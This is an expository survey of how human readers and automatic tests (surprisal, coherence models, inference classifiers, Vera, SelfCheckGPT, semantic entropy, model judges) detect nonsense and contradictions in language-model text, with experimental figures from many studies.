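*ConWriter* always checks each new scene against its record of the story's facts, rewrites the sentences that conflict with it, and adds the scene's facts only when the scene passes. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, this halved the errors detected across 20 stories of 12,000 words each, from about 16 to 8.

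## How well human readers notice nonsense

Contradictions in a long story are hard to catch partly because the conflicting passages may be thousands of words apart. But readers also miss nonsense in a single short sentence, even when warned to look for it.

### The Moses illusion

When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, most people answer "two", although they know that the story is about Noah. Psychologists call this the Moses illusion. *Moses, money, and multiple-choice* (Speckmann and Unkelbach, 2020) describes the 1981 experiment by Erickson and Mattson that made it famous. The participants knew that some questions might be impossible to answer, yet they gave the tempting answer to 52.3% of the distorted ones. They made fewer errors (26.5%) when they had to judge whether a statement was true or false and the name came at the start. The illusion disappeared when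 the name was unrelated to the story, such as Nixon.

Speckmann and Unkelbach ran four experiments with about 900 people. Each participant answered 40 multiple-choice questions, half of them distorted, and one option was always that the question had no answer. In the first two experiments, participants chose the tempting answer to about half of the distorted questions. Lack of knowledge explains very little of this, because the rate in the second experiment only fell from 54% to 52% when Speckmann and Unkelbach counted just the questions whose correct term the participant could supply afterwards.

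In the other two experiments, some participants could earn up to €12 for correct answers and lost money for wrong ones. On average, participants with no money at stake fell for 8.9 of the 20 distorted questions, and those who could earn the most fell for 7.8. The payments did not significantly raise the number of correct answers, because participants with money at stake mostly responded by skipping more questions. Participants also wrongly rejected about two of the 20 undistorted questions as unanswerable.

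The Moses question rests on an ordinary falsehood, since we can easily imagine a version of the story with Moses in it. People miss conceptual mistakes too. *Depth of Processing and Semantic Anomalies* (Bohan, 2007) describes an experiment in which nearly 90% of people answered yes to "Can a man marry his widow's sister?", even though a man who has a widow is dead.

A font that is hard to read may help people notice nonsense. Song and Schwarz (2008), in *Fluency and the Detection of Misleading Questions*, printed the Moses question in clear black type for some students and in a grey script for others. The error was missed by 15 of the 17 students who read the clear version and 8 of the 15 who read the script. In a second experiment, which asked what swallowed Joshua (it was Jonah), 14 of 30 missed the error in the clear type and 7 of 30 in the script. But in the first experiment the script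 also reduced correct answers to an ordinary question about Switzerland, from 15 of 17 to 8 of 15. Song and Schwarz think that text which is easy to read feels familiar, and that people check familiar material less. If they are right, the smooth grammar of machine text might make readers check it less. That is a guess, since the experiments varied only the font and the groups were very small.

### Why related words slip through

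Speckmann and Unkelbach favor partial matching as the explanation. A reader compares the question with what they remember and accepts it if enough of it fits. Moses fits well, while Nixon doesn't fit at all, because Moses and Noah are both Old Testament figures who received commands from God and whose stories involve water.

Readers quickly notice a glaring mismatch. Bohan describes an eye-tracking experiment in which people read either "That's the pistol with which the man shot the gangster" or the same sentence with *garage* in place of *pistol*. They looked longer at *shot* in the garage version, so they had begun to combine the words' meanings by the time they reached the verb.

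Michaelov and colleagues found that models often preferred an impossible word related to the topic to a possible but unrelated one. Many of a model's errors therefore probably involve related words, which are also the errors readers are worst at catching. Readers may miss a fire in a story about a sunken ship because it is related to the topic, as Moses is to a question about Noah's ark and Nixon is not.

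Ferreira and Patson (2007), in *The 'Good Enough' Approach to Language Comprehension*, attribute such failures to how people generally read. People build only as much of a sentence's meaning as their task needs and rely on shortcuts, such as assuming that the first noun names whoever is acting. Ferreira and Patson report that many students who heard "the dog was bitten by the man" afterwards named the dog as the biter, although the sentence was clear and there was little time pressure. After reading "While Mary bathed the baby played in the crib", most people say that Mary bathed the baby. The grammar doesn't allow this reading, because "the baby" is the subject of "played".

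People also repair sentences. Ferreira and Patson give the example of a speaker who says "I left the briefcase in my cigar". A listener who took these words literally would misunderstand, so it is useful to swap the nouns readily. One experiment recorded electrical activity in the brain while people read that a fox shot a poacher. The response that normally follows a word whose meaning does not fit was absent, but there was a later response of a type that researchers associate with reworking a sentence's grammar. The experimenters concluded that readers had first understood the sensible version, that the poacher shot the fox.

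Readers can mentally correct a sentence well when the speaker meant something sensible but garbled it. A model's impossible sentence may not be a garbled version of anything, in which case the reader supplies a meaning the text never had.

One of the samples that OpenAI published with GPT-2 shows how easily readers can miss nonsense. In it, scientists rebuild the brain of John F. Kennedy with tissue from around his upper chest, and the size of a human brain is given as about one and a half cubic centimeters, nearly a thousand times too small. But the passage also mentions tissue, samples, analysis and a university, all of which belong in a medical report, so somebody skimming it will come away with a plausible gist. To notice the error in size, they have to stop and picture a brain that small.

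The evidence for the "good enough" account is less consistent than these examples suggest. Frances (2024), in *Good enough processing*, found 531 works that cited the original 2002 proposal, but only 21 that tested its main claims directly on healthy adults, and judged their results mixed. In a Czech experiment, for instance, people who read misleading sentences gave more wrong answers even to questions unrelated to the expected misreading, so such sentences may simply be hard to understand.

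Researchers also disagree about whether people could read more carefully if they tried. According to the "good enough" account, people read deeply when the task requires it, and Bohan found that detection varied with the instructions and with how much else readers had to process. If that account is right, Speckmann and Unkelbach's payments should have helped a lot, but they hardly helped. Perhaps the payments made people try harder without telling them what to do differently. If so, training and a specific task should work better than a general wish to be careful.

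### Ten kinds of fault

Dou, Forbes and colleagues (2021), in *Is GPT-3 Text Indistinguishable from Human Text?*, asked readers to mark the exact words that were wrong, choose a type of fault, rate its severity from 1 to 3 and explain it. They called this method SCARECROW and settled on ten types of fault after trial rounds in which 30 crowdworkers marked 60 paragraphs.

| Type | Example |
|---|---|
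| Grammar and usage | cats feel "emoticons" |
| Off-prompt | a text about dogs as the new kids turns to dental visits |
| Redundant | "poor service or service that is bad" |
| Self-contradiction | a company plans layoffs but no cut in working hours |
| Incoherent | somebody draws a map of cheese toast on her toast |
| Bad math | "£1,000 ($18,868)" |
| Encyclopedic | Justin Trudeau is prime minister of Japan |
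| Commonsense | a spa makes a dress |
| Needs Google | an unknown artist lives in Pensacola |
| Technical jargon | "photovoltaic" |

Dou and colleagues treat the last two as places where a reader would need outside help, not as errors. A hallucination about an obscure person would usually be marked "needs Google". The encyclopedic errors are ordinary falsehoods. Most nonsense falls under self-contradiction, incoherence and commonsense. A house fire at the bottom of a lake, for example, would be a commonsense error.

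The texts were single paragraphs of 80 to 145 tokens that continued the first sentence of a news article from January 2020. Four models wrote them: GPT-2 Small, the largest GPT-2, GPT-3, and Grover, a model the size of the largest GPT-2 but trained on news. Dou and colleagues mixed in the real continuations and did not tell readers which were which. They paid each crowdworker $40 to take a training course with a test, and kept those who scored at least 90 out of 100. Ten workers then read each of the 1,300 paragraphs, producing 13,000 annotations with more than 41,000 marked passages.

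Dou and colleagues mainly measured the share of a text's words that readers marked. This share fell from GPT-2 Small to GPT-3 for encyclopedic, commonsense and incoherent errors. For grammar, bad math and off-prompt text, GPT-3 was no better than the larger of the older models. GPT-2 Small repeated words, as in "starting to start", while GPT-3 would restate one idea for several sentences.

Self-contradiction was less common in text from GPT-2 Small than in text from most of the larger models. Dou and colleagues suggest that the small model's text was so incoherent and off-topic that it seldom made a clear point that it could then contradict. A rise in contradictions can therefore be a side effect of improvement, so comparing models on that measure alone can be misleading.

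### The effect of decoding

Sampling settings mattered as much as model size. Dou and colleagues ran GPT-3 with several values of temperature and top-p, with and without a frequency penalty, which lowers a token's score for each time the text has already used it. Always taking the most probable token without the penalty gave the worst results of all. Readers marked more of that text than they did for the largest GPT-2, which has less than a hundredth of the parameters. The same rule gave the best results when combined with the full penalty, and readers then marked about as few errors as in the journalists' paragraphs.

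The two types of fault that changed most visibly explain this. GPT-3 wandered off the subject when sampling was more random and repeated itself when sampling was less random. The penalty directly suppresses repetition, so the decoder can stick to probable words without repeating itself as much. Dou and colleagues tested the penalty on paragraphs, and only at its two extremes, none and full. In a longer text, a full penalty would also penalize names and other words that have to recur.

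### How far to trust the marks

Readers marked equal numbers of errors in the journalists' text and in text from GPT-3 at its best setting, but the marks on GPT-3's text seem to have been correct more often. Dou and colleagues took 160 of the marks, half from each source, and one of them checked each by careful reading. After weighting the results by how common each type of error was, they estimated that 48% of the marks in GPT-3's text pointed to real errors, against 9% in the human text. If that is right, GPT-3 at its best setting made roughly five times as many real errors as the journalists. The estimate is rough because it rests on one person's judgment of only ten marks for each type of error from each source.

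This can happen even if readers are no more careless with the better text. Suppose a reader catches half of all nonsensical sentences and wrongly marks one sensible sentence in 50. In a text of 1,000 sentences with 40 nonsensical ones, the reader marks about 39 sentences, and 20 of them (51%) are real errors. If only four sentences are nonsensical, the reader marks about 22, and two of them (9%) are real errors. The share of correct marks falls in the same way for any imperfect test when the fault it is meant to detect becomes rarer.

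Dou and colleagues collected the human-written articles from web pages, and links and advertisements sometimes interrupted the sentences. Readers reasonably marked these as faults, but the final estimate leaves them out because they were not part of the writing.

Individual workers also missed most of what the others marked. On average, a single worker marked 15% of the words that any of the other nine had marked as incoherent, 9% of those marked as self-contradictory, and 2% of those marked as commonsense errors, the lowest share of all ten types. This comparison is harsh on the single worker because the others' marks include false alarms. But only 17% of the words that a worker marked as commonsense errors were marked as such by anyone else.

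The readers' explanations suggest that they disagreed partly because some noticed errors that others missed, and partly because they had different ideas of what counts as an error. One reader objected to a self-contradiction by asking, "How can they end up with a title if they lost in the finale?" That fault is plain once somebody points it out. Another reader marked a Sicilian restaurant that sold Chinese take-out as a commonsense error. Such a restaurant is unusual but possible, and many readers would let it pass. The commonsense type includes both the improbable and the impossible, so readers can differ on where to draw the line.

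Dou and colleagues advise assuming that each reader misses a lot and combining the marks of several readers. If one proofreader finds nothing wrong with a text, that is very little evidence that it makes sense.

### Fooling people and fooling programs

In *Automatic Detection of Generated Text is Easiest when Humans are Fooled*, Ippolito, Callison-Burch and colleagues (2019) instead asked readers whether a person or a computer had written a passage. The machine passages came from GPT-2 Large, with three decoding rules. Readers guessed after seeing the first 16 tokens, again after seeing twice as many, and so on up to 192.

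Untrained crowdworkers did no better than chance, even on the longest passages. University students who had first discussed ten examples as a group were right 71.4% of the time, and the best scored 85% or more. That is a large effect for such a short lesson, although the students may have differed from the crowdworkers in other ways, such as their command of English or their patience.

Ippolito and colleagues also trained versions of BERT for the same task, each on 250,000 machine passages generated with one decoding rule and 250,000 human ones. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on passages of 192 tokens, where guessing would score 50%.

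| Decoding rule | BERT | Trained students |
|---|---|---|
| Top-k, k = 40 | 88% | 64% |
| Top-p, p = 0.96 | 81% | 77% |
| Pure sampling | 79% | 71% |

Top-k text was the hardest for people to detect and the easiest for the program. Top-k sampling excludes every improbable token, which removes many of the bizarre words that people notice. It also makes common words slightly too common throughout the text, which a program can measure but a human reader doesn't count. Even a simple classifier that counted words and ignored their order recognized 79% of top-k passages correctly, compared with about 60% for the other two sampling rules.

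So these programs could do well without detecting any nonsense. They could also fail when the text came from a different sampling method. A version of BERT trained on top-k text scored 44% on text from pure sampling, worse than guessing, because it relied on an excess of common words that purely sampled text doesn't have.

Ippolito and colleagues report that people generally get better at the task, and programs worse, as the decoder admits more unlikely words. The contrast between top-k and the other two rules supports this. People did worse with pure sampling than with top-p, which goes against the trend, but the students gave only 475 sets of answers in total, and the researchers treat those two rules as equally hard.

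### Nonsense and authorship are separate questions

People often confuse noticing nonsense with detecting machine text, because in the days of GPT-2 nonsense was the best clue that a machine had written something. The students in Ippolito and colleagues' experiment recognized one machine text partly by its topic drift and false statements, including a description of Atlanta as the "information hub of the nation's capital". They also mistook some human passages for machine text, often because removing the web formatting had left stray text in the sentences. Annotators in SCARECROW also marked this kind of leftover text as errors.

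Another passage led to the opposite mistake. GPT-2 had written an announcement for an event in what appears to be a video game, set in an underwater world with a level called "Polar Lava". At least two of the trained students decided that a person had written it. They may well have noticed the lava, but a game can have lava under water, and a reader who finds it odd can attribute it to the designers. Their mistake about the author is therefore weak evidence of whether they would have caught a real impossibility.

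GPT-3 is the clearest case of the two tasks giving different results. Clark and colleagues (2021), whose work prompted SCARECROW, found that ordinary crowdworkers could no longer tell its writing from a person's. Dou and colleagues' trained readers, who looked for particular faults, found measurable differences between the same model's text and human writing. So a model can pass for human and still write nonsense, perhaps because the nonsense is of a kind that people forgive or overlook in each other's writing.

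In a task called RoFT (Dugan and colleagues, 2020), readers try to find the point where a text switches from human to machine writing, and give their reasons. Dou and colleagues describe it as an indirect measure of quality, on the assumption that good machine text makes the switch hard to notice. But a reader may place the switch too late either because the machine's first sentences made sense or because the reader failed to notice that they didn't. The guess alone doesn't show which happened, so the reasons are more useful for studying nonsense.

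### Readers and newer models

The error rates in SCARECROW are out of date, but its account of how hard errors are to identify applies better to newer models. Dou and colleagues expected more realistic text to demand more effort from readers and produce a higher proportion of false alarms. They noted that GPT-3's mistakes already took more thought to explain than those of smaller models.

People can still confirm nonsense in recent text when they know where to look. In GPT-5.6 Luna's horror story, the bishop's name changes, and the mistake is obvious to anyone who sees the two passages side by side. Finding such passages unaided is much harder. The two novelists who checked stories for *Lost in Stories* missed most of the planted contradictions, though they were reading in a hurry.

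## Automatic tests for nonsense: surprise, contradiction and repeated sampling

A program could in principle catch nonsense that readers miss because they skim or lose patience. No program can measure sense directly, so researchers have measured how probable the words are and checked whether sentences contradict each other, whether a statement fits common sense, and whether a model gives the same answer when asked again.

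### Surprisal

The simplest test needs a text and a language model, which may or may not be the model that wrote the text. A program runs the model over the text, records the probability of each token given the ones before it, and averages the surprisals:

mean surprisal = −(1/n) × Σ ln p(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁)

where t₁ to tₙ are the tokens. The hope is that nonsense will have a high average.

Suppose a passage describes divers on the seabed, and the next sentence is one of the two in this table. The probabilities are invented.

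| Impossible sentence | Probability | Surprisal | Sensible sentence | Probability | Surprisal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0.2 | 1.61 | The | 0.2 | 1.61 |
| divers | 0.1 | 2.30 | divers | 0.1 | 2.30 |
| lit | 0.01 | 4.61 | found | 0.05 | 3.00 |
| a | 0.5 | 0.69 | an | 0.1 | 2.30 |
| fire | 0.4 | 0.92 | eel | 0.02 | 3.91 |
| **Mean** | | **2.03** | | | **2.62** |

The impossible sentence has the lower average surprisal because its only surprising word is *lit*, and *fire* is predictable after *lit a*. The sensible sentence has a higher average because an eel is one of many things divers might find. A program that used the highest surprisal in each sentence would correctly flag the impossible sentence here (4.61 against 3.91), but it would also flag most sentences that contain an unusual name.

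In *Is Incoherence Surprising?*, Beyer, Loáiciga and Schlangen (2021) altered coherent texts and counted how often the smallest GPT-2 model gave the altered version the higher mean surprisal. Guessing would score 50%.

| Alteration | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Dialogue, all lines shuffled | 96% |
| Five-sentence story, all sentences shuffled | 86% |
| Dialogue, all but the last line shuffled | 72% |
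| Story, all but the last sentence shuffled | 50% |
| Story with an implausible ending | 61% |

Beyer and colleagues measured surprisal only on the last line or sentence in the two tests that left the end in place. For stories, the success rate was no better than guessing. One reason is that a shuffled story can still lead naturally into its last sentence, but that doesn't explain the weak result for implausible endings. In one story, the narrator dances terribly and breaks a friend's toe, and in the false ending the friends keep inviting the narrator because the narrator is so much fun.

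Contradictions also raised surprisal only slightly. After somebody says they are a nurse, the remark "i am a kindergarten teacher" should be more surprising from the same speaker than from a new one. It was in 59% of such cases for DialoGPT, a version of GPT-2 trained further on Reddit conversations. Both models are small and old, and Beyer and colleagues had no human scores for comparison.

### Why a threshold fails

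These experiments compare two versions of one text. A detector in normal use has only one version, so it needs a fixed threshold above which it reports nonsense.

Rare but true sentences often exceed any useful surprise threshold. A correct sentence about an obscure village and the year its church burned down, for example, contains several tokens no model could predict.

A model's own nonsense tends to fall below the surprise threshold. The model chose those words because it gave them a fair probability, and top-k or top-p sampling had already removed most of the tokens that a threshold would catch. Impossible words that fit the topic also start with a high probability. Similarly, *An Information–Theoretic Model of Abduction for Detecting Hallucinations in Explanations* points out that a model can confidently produce an invalid explanation, whereas methods based on surprise assume that errors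 look statistically odd.

For *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) asked five models 22,267 factual questions, before and after post-training, and calculated the average probability (the geometric mean) of the tokens in each answer. The base version of Mistral 7B gave 2,475 answers with an average of at least 0.95, and 4% of them were wrong. The post-trained version gave 5,499 such answers, and 25% were wrong. Across the five models, the number of these near-certain errors rose 10- to 35-fold. The increase depends on the set-up. For Qwen3 8B, it was 35-fold in the main comparison and tenfold in another. These were factual errors, but a surprisal threshold would also miss nonsense to which a model assigned high probability.

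### Models trained to score coherence

Researchers can also train a network to score a whole document for coherence. Nobody has to label the training data, because a program can use a newspaper article as the coherent example and shuffle its sentences to make an incoherent one.

Jwalapuram, Joty and Lin (2021), in *Rethinking Self-Supervision Objectives for Generalizable Coherence Modeling*, used XLNet, a transformer that had already learned from a large amount of text. It converts a document into a list of numbers, and a final layer turns the list into a score f. The basic training method compares an original with one shuffled version:

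loss = max(0, τ − f(original) + f(shuffled))

Here τ is the margin by which the original should outscore the shuffled version. If τ is 1, and the original scores 2.5 while the shuffled version scores 2.0, then the loss is 0.5. The loss falls to zero once the original scores at least 1 higher.

A stricter method compares the original with five shuffled versions at once:

loss = −ln [exp(f(original)) / (exp(f(original)) + Σ exp(f(shuffledⱼ) − τ))]

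In the final version, Jwalapuram and colleagues also made the examples harder. For each article, they generated 50 shuffled copies and trained the network on the five it currently scored as most coherent.

Earlier coherence models could distinguish an original *Wall Street Journal* article from a shuffled copy more than 90% of the time, but they did little better than chance on most other tests. The new model scored 98.6% on shuffled articles and 75% on distinguishing true story endings from implausible ones. *Evaluating Document Coherence Modelling* (Shen, Mistica and colleagues, 2021) had introduced a test that replaces one sentence of a document with a sentence from a similar document. The new model transferred fairly well to this test, picking the original for 93% of news articles and 72% of Wikipedia passages.

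Shen and colleagues had set a harder task, in which a model sees a single document and must decide whether it contains an intruder. The best model they trained, ALBERT, was right on 81.7% of Wikipedia passages when trained on Wikipedia, but on only 66.6% when trained on CNN articles. Always answering "no intruder" would have scored 57.3%, and crowdworkers scored 66.6%. ALBERT's lead over the crowdworkers on Wikipedia may come partly from remembering some of the articles, because it had learned from Wikipedia before the experiment. Of 181 intruders that ALBERT caught and people missed, 97% could be recognized only by checking facts.

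Shen and colleagues also altered about 100 sentences by hand in each of eight ways. The model that Jwalapuram and colleagues trained had to score the original text above the altered text, and the table gives some of its results.

| Alteration | Example | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong pronoun | a mother becomes "he" | 100% |
| Future for past | a team "will finish first" in 2014 | 96% |
| Impossible number | a career record of 6.7 wins | 80% |
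| Added "not" | a man was "not named" captain of a team he led | 78% |
| Wrong conjunction | "but" in place of "and" | 78% |

The model always detected a pronoun that did not match the person, but it missed a fifth of the impossible numbers, the errors most like a fire under water. Its training probably explains the difference. Each sentence in a shuffled article still makes sense on its own, so training on shuffled articles provides no examples of impossible sentences labelled as incoherent. The model might therefore give a good score to a well-ordered report about a house burning at the bottom of a lake.

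### Testing pairs of sentences for contradiction

A natural language inference classifier takes a premise and a hypothesis and gives separate probabilities that the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. If the premise is "The divers lit a fire", then "Somebody lit a fire" is entailed, "Nobody lit a fire" is a contradiction and "The divers were cold" is neutral.

Mersinias and Mahowald (2023), in *For Generated Text, Is NLI-Neutral Text the Best Text?*, tried such a classifier on GPT-3 text from SCARECROW, a collection in which readers had marked faults. They used the human-written opening as the premise and GPT-3's text as the hypothesis, and counted a fault only if at least half of the readers had marked it. The table shows the share of each kind of text that the classifier labelled a contradiction, at a low and a high value of p in top-p sampling.

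| Readers' label | p = 0.4 | p = 0.96 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1.7% | 7.9% |
| Off-prompt | 12.5% | 23.1% |
| Self-contradictory | 25.0% | 20.0% |
| Incoherent | no examples | 31.8% |

The contradiction label was much more common in faulty text, but the classifier still labelled at least three-quarters of the self-contradictory text neutral. The premise was only the opening, so the classifier may have missed conflicts between GPT-3's own sentences. Some of the percentages also seem to come from very small counts (31.8% is 7 out of 22), so the exact values are unreliable.

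Mersinias and Mahowald then used the classifier to filter sentences as another model, GPT-J, generated them. In the best version, a new sentence was kept only if the classifier gave "neutral" a probability above 0.85 when comparing it with each earlier sentence. This excludes repetition as well as contradiction. Two annotators rated the filtered text 0.5 to 0.7 points higher than unfiltered text on a five-point scale, but Mersinias and Mahowald consider the method impractical at scale.

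The amount of computation grows quickly with length because a text of n sentences has n(n − 1)/2 pairs to check. A story of 9,000 words might have 600 sentences and so about 180,000 pairs, and a story ten times as long would have about 18 million. If the classifier wrongly reported one consistent pair in a thousand, the shorter story would produce about 180 false alarms. A program could save work by comparing only sentences that mention the same people or things, but it might then miss the contradiction between "The village stood on the seabed" and "They sat down around the campfire", which have nothing obvious in common.

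Those two sentences also conflict only if the reader adds that the seabed is under water, where campfires don't burn. A classifier can easily label the pair neutral, since neither sentence directly contradicts the other. Adding "Campfires cannot burn on the seabed" as a premise would make the contradiction plain, but a program would first have to identify this missing fact.

Some contradictions appear only when three or more sentences are considered together. "The ship left on Monday", "The voyage took two days" and "The ship arrived on Friday" cannot all be true of one voyage in one week, but any two of them can.

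### Vera, a classifier for common sense

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) trained a model called Vera to supply this kind of missing knowledge. Vera takes a single statement and returns a plausibility score from 0 to 1.

Its developers needed millions of true and false statements, which people seldom write down in pairs. They converted the questions in 19 collections into statements, with a multiple-choice question yielding one true statement and several false ones. They also took true statements from two databases of common knowledge and made false ones by replacing the subjects at random. This produced about 7 million statements.

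Vera is built on the encoder of Google's T5 model, which has about 5 billion parameters. It reads the statement and computes one number z, which a formula turns into the score:

score = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

Training combined three losses. The first penalized wrong true-or-false labels. The second compared statements from the same question and rewarded the model for scoring the true one highest. The third made the activations of true statements resemble each other and differ from those of false ones. This third loss helped most on new kinds of question. After training, the developers divided z by a constant so that, for example, about 80% of statements with a score of 0.8 would be true.

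On average, Vera answered 85.5% of questions correctly on the benchmarks it had trained on and 82% to 83% on others. Most of these benchmarks were multiple-choice, and Vera's answer was the option whose statement got the highest score. The 2023 version of GPT-4 answered between 70% and 77% correctly, though Vera's developers could not see its raw scores and so may have underestimated its accuracy.

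They also collected 27 commonsense errors by ChatGPT that people had posted online, and wrote a corrected version of each. ChatGPT had written that a marble would sink in mercury because it is much less dense than mercury. Vera gave this a score of 0.04 and the corrected version 0.96. But it rated as plausible the claims that a lunar eclipse can follow a solar eclipse by one day and that a triangle can have a diagonal. Vera caught 20 of the 27 errors (74%) and wrongly flagged two of the corrected versions, so 91% of the statements it flagged were errors.

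A larger share of Vera's alarms would be false in text with fewer errors, as with human readers. If only one statement in a hundred were wrong, about nine in ten alarms would be false, compared with half in this test.

Vera's developers report that it is not very robust to paraphrase and negation, and that they did not design it for long texts or fictional worlds. It also needs statements that make sense without context. "They sat down around the campfire" is plausible on its own. To catch the error, a program would have to find the relevant earlier sentence and give Vera something like "They sat around a campfire on the seabed", though that sentence could be acceptable in a cartoon.

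### Repeated sampling

If a model has no firm basis for a claim, it may say something different when it answers again. Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023), in *SelfCheckGPT*, turned this idea into a test that needs only a model's text, without its probabilities or an outside source of facts. The program gives the model the same prompt 20 more times at a temperature of 1 and compares each sentence of the original answer with the new samples. One version of the test uses an inference classifier:

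score(sentence) = (1/N) × Σ P(contradiction | sample n, sentence)

where N is the number of samples. A sentence that most samples contradict gets a score near 1. Other versions compare the wording, generate quiz questions from the answer, or ask a language model whether each sample supports the sentence.

Manakul and colleagues had GPT-3 write 238 Wikipedia-style articles, mostly about people, and checked all 1,908 sentences by hand. They scored each test by the area under its precision-recall curve, which combines precision (the share of flagged sentences that are wrong) with recall (the share of wrong sentences that the test flags).

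| Test | All inaccurate sentences | Serious errors in partly accurate articles |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 73.0 | 29.7 |
| Mean surprisal, LLaMA 30B | 75.4 | 30.3 |
| Mean surprisal, GPT-3 | 83.2 | 38.9 |
| Repeated sampling, inference classifier | 92.5 | 45.2 |
| Repeated sampling, language model | 93.4 | 53.2 |

The scores in the first column are high partly because 73% of the sentences were inaccurate, so guessing scores 73. Repeated sampling still clearly beat surprisal in both columns. LLaMA's surprisal was barely better than guessing, perhaps because a second model assigns low probability to the first one's ordinary phrasing. Repeated sampling takes a lot of computation, since an average article of eight sentences needs 20 new samples and 160 comparisons. Manakul and colleagues therefore suggest that the version with the inference classifier may be the most practical.

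Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, measure disagreement between answers by their meaning. Their program samples several answers to a question and puts two of them in the same cluster if each entails the other. It then computes entropy over the clusters:

semantic entropy = −Σ P(c) × ln P(c)

In the simplest version, P(c) is the share of the answers in cluster c. Suppose a model has told a story about a burning ship that sank, and a program asks it five times what put out the fire:

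| Answer | Cluster |
|---|---|
| The sea put it out. | A |
| Seawater extinguished it. | A |
| The sea did. | A |
| The crew smothered it with sand. | B |
| It is still burning on the seabed. | C |

The clusters have shares of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, so the semantic entropy is 0.95. Treating every wording as a different answer would give 1.61, the maximum for five answers, even though three of them mean the same thing. If all five did, the semantic entropy would be 0.

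Farquhar and colleagues used ten answers per question and scored the method by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen right one. Random guessing would score 0.5. Over 30 combinations of models and question sets, semantic entropy averaged 0.790, and ordinary entropy, which ignores meaning, averaged 0.691. The clustering sometimes fails. In one case it separated answers giving a launch date of 1998 from those giving 1 October 1998, so it treated a correct answer as suspicious.

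Neither method works well for stories. Twenty continuations of the same opening will have twenty different plots, so disagreement between them doesn't indicate an error. Farquhar and colleagues had a milder form of this problem with biographies, where one sample might discuss a person's family and the next their career. They solved it by splitting the text into claims, writing questions that each claim would answer, and sampling answers to those questions.

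*Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) describes another way to adapt the entropy measure to single claims. It involves drawing 25 samples, labelling whether each one entails the claim, contradicts it or is neutral, and computing the entropy of the labels. If all 25 samples contradict the claim, the labels agree and the entropy is 0, so the test does not flag the claim, whereas SelfCheckGPT's contradiction score would be close to 1.

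### Errors that a model repeats

If the model in the example had answered all five times that the fire was still burning on the seabed, the semantic entropy would have been 0 and the answers would have passed the test. Farquhar and colleagues say that their method does not help with systematic errors. They designed it for confabulations, which they define as wrong answers that change arbitrarily from one sample to the next. *Self-Attention as Transport* (2026) describes the same limit for SelfCheckGPT.

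Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how much this matters in *Too Consistent to Detect*. They drew 15 samples for each wrong answer from four post-trained models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, and separated errors that appeared in every sample from errors that varied. The table gives the range of AUROC across the four models and two sets of questions. The probes are simple classifiers trained on labelled answers to recognize errors from a model's activations.

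| Method | Errors that vary | Errors repeated every time |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0.65 to 0.86 | 0.46 to 0.63 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.82 to 0.92 | 0.36 to 0.54 |
| Probe on the model's own activations | 0.86 to 0.96 | 0.75 to 0.86 |
| Probe that also uses a second model | 0.89 to 0.98 | 0.81 to 0.93 |

Semantic entropy did poorly on repeated errors almost by definition, because an answer that every sample repeats has no entropy. Token probabilities and probes also did worse on these errors, which is more informative. In larger models, errors that varied between samples became much rarer, but repeated errors did not.

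The overall score of semantic entropy therefore depends heavily on the mix of errors. If a share w of the errors is repeated, then

AUROC = w × AUROC(repeated) + (1 − w) × AUROC(varying)

If the score is 0.45 for repeated errors and 0.90 for the others, roughly the middle of Tan and colleagues' ranges, the overall score is 0.81 when 20% of the errors are repeated and 0.59 when 70% are.

Recent evaluations have produced scores near the bottom of this range or below it. *BEACON* (2026) reports 0.595 for semantic entropy alone and 0.579 for SelfCheckGPT-style checks, compared with 0.825 for a combination of 31 signals. Huang and colleagues found that semantic entropy scored 0.78 on base models but only 0.51 on post-trained ones. When they sampled again, the post-trained models repeated the same false answer for 68.4% of their confident errors.

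Post-training can't be the whole explanation, because Farquhar and colleagues also tested post-trained models and got 0.79. Their models were older, and they sampled at a temperature of 1, while Huang and colleagues used 0.7 in their test of repeated errors. A lower temperature makes samples more alike, which reduces the disagreement that the test relies on.

A second model can help because it tends to make different mistakes. Of the questions on which Qwen2.5 14B gave the same wrong answer every time, Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6%. Tan and colleagues therefore had a second model read the first one's answers and trained another probe on the second model's activations. For repeated errors by Qwen2.5 7B on science questions, a probe on Qwen's own activations scored 0.825, one on Llama 3.1 70B's activations scored 0.874, and the two together scored 0.879. Llama,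 which is ten times as large as Qwen2.5 7B, accounted for nearly all of the improvement.

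## Asking a language model whether a text makes sense

A probe on a second model's activations requires labelled examples and access to a network's internals. Most people who want to check a text have neither, but they can paste it into a chatbot and ask whether it makes sense. A chatbot used this way is a model judge, like the more elaborate checker for ConStory-Bench. Researchers give the judge the text with an instruction, such as to rate a story's coherence from 1 to 7, and take the verdict from the reply.

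People use this method in the hope that checking a text is easier than writing it. A model writing a story picks each word before the later ones exist, while a model judging the story has the finished text and only has to give a verdict. When Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-4 separately about false justifications it had given, it rejected most of them, which supports this hope. But they had already picked out the doubtful claim, whereas a model judging a whole story has to find it.

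A language model judging whether a text makes sense can err by accepting nonsense or by rejecting text that is odd but sensible. A low rate of one error means little unless the rate of the other is also known, because a model that rejected every text would never accept nonsense.

### How many eyes does a foot have?

In *Giving GPT-3 a Turing Test*, Lacker (2020) asked nonsense questions of GPT-3, which was then a base model. To get it to answer, he first gave it a prompt of five ordinary questions with their correct answers. GPT-3 correctly answered that a giraffe has two eyes, but it also answered that Lacker's foot has two eyes, that the sun has one, and that it takes two rainbows to jump from Hawaii to seventeen. When he asked whether it understood these questions, it answered that it did.

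Every question in the prompt had a straightforward answer, so another such answer was the most likely continuation. Nick Cammarata of OpenAI changed the prompt to describe an AI that answers normal questions and replies "yo be real" to nonsense, and added two examples. Sabeti (2020) tested a longer version of this prompt in *Teaching GPT-3 to Identify Nonsense*. GPT-3 rejected 14 of 15 nonsense questions, including questions about a foot's eyes and how much red weighs. It missed only "How do I calculate the volume of a square?", a mistake people also make. The same model could therefore recognize much nonsense when the prompt made rejection a likely reply.

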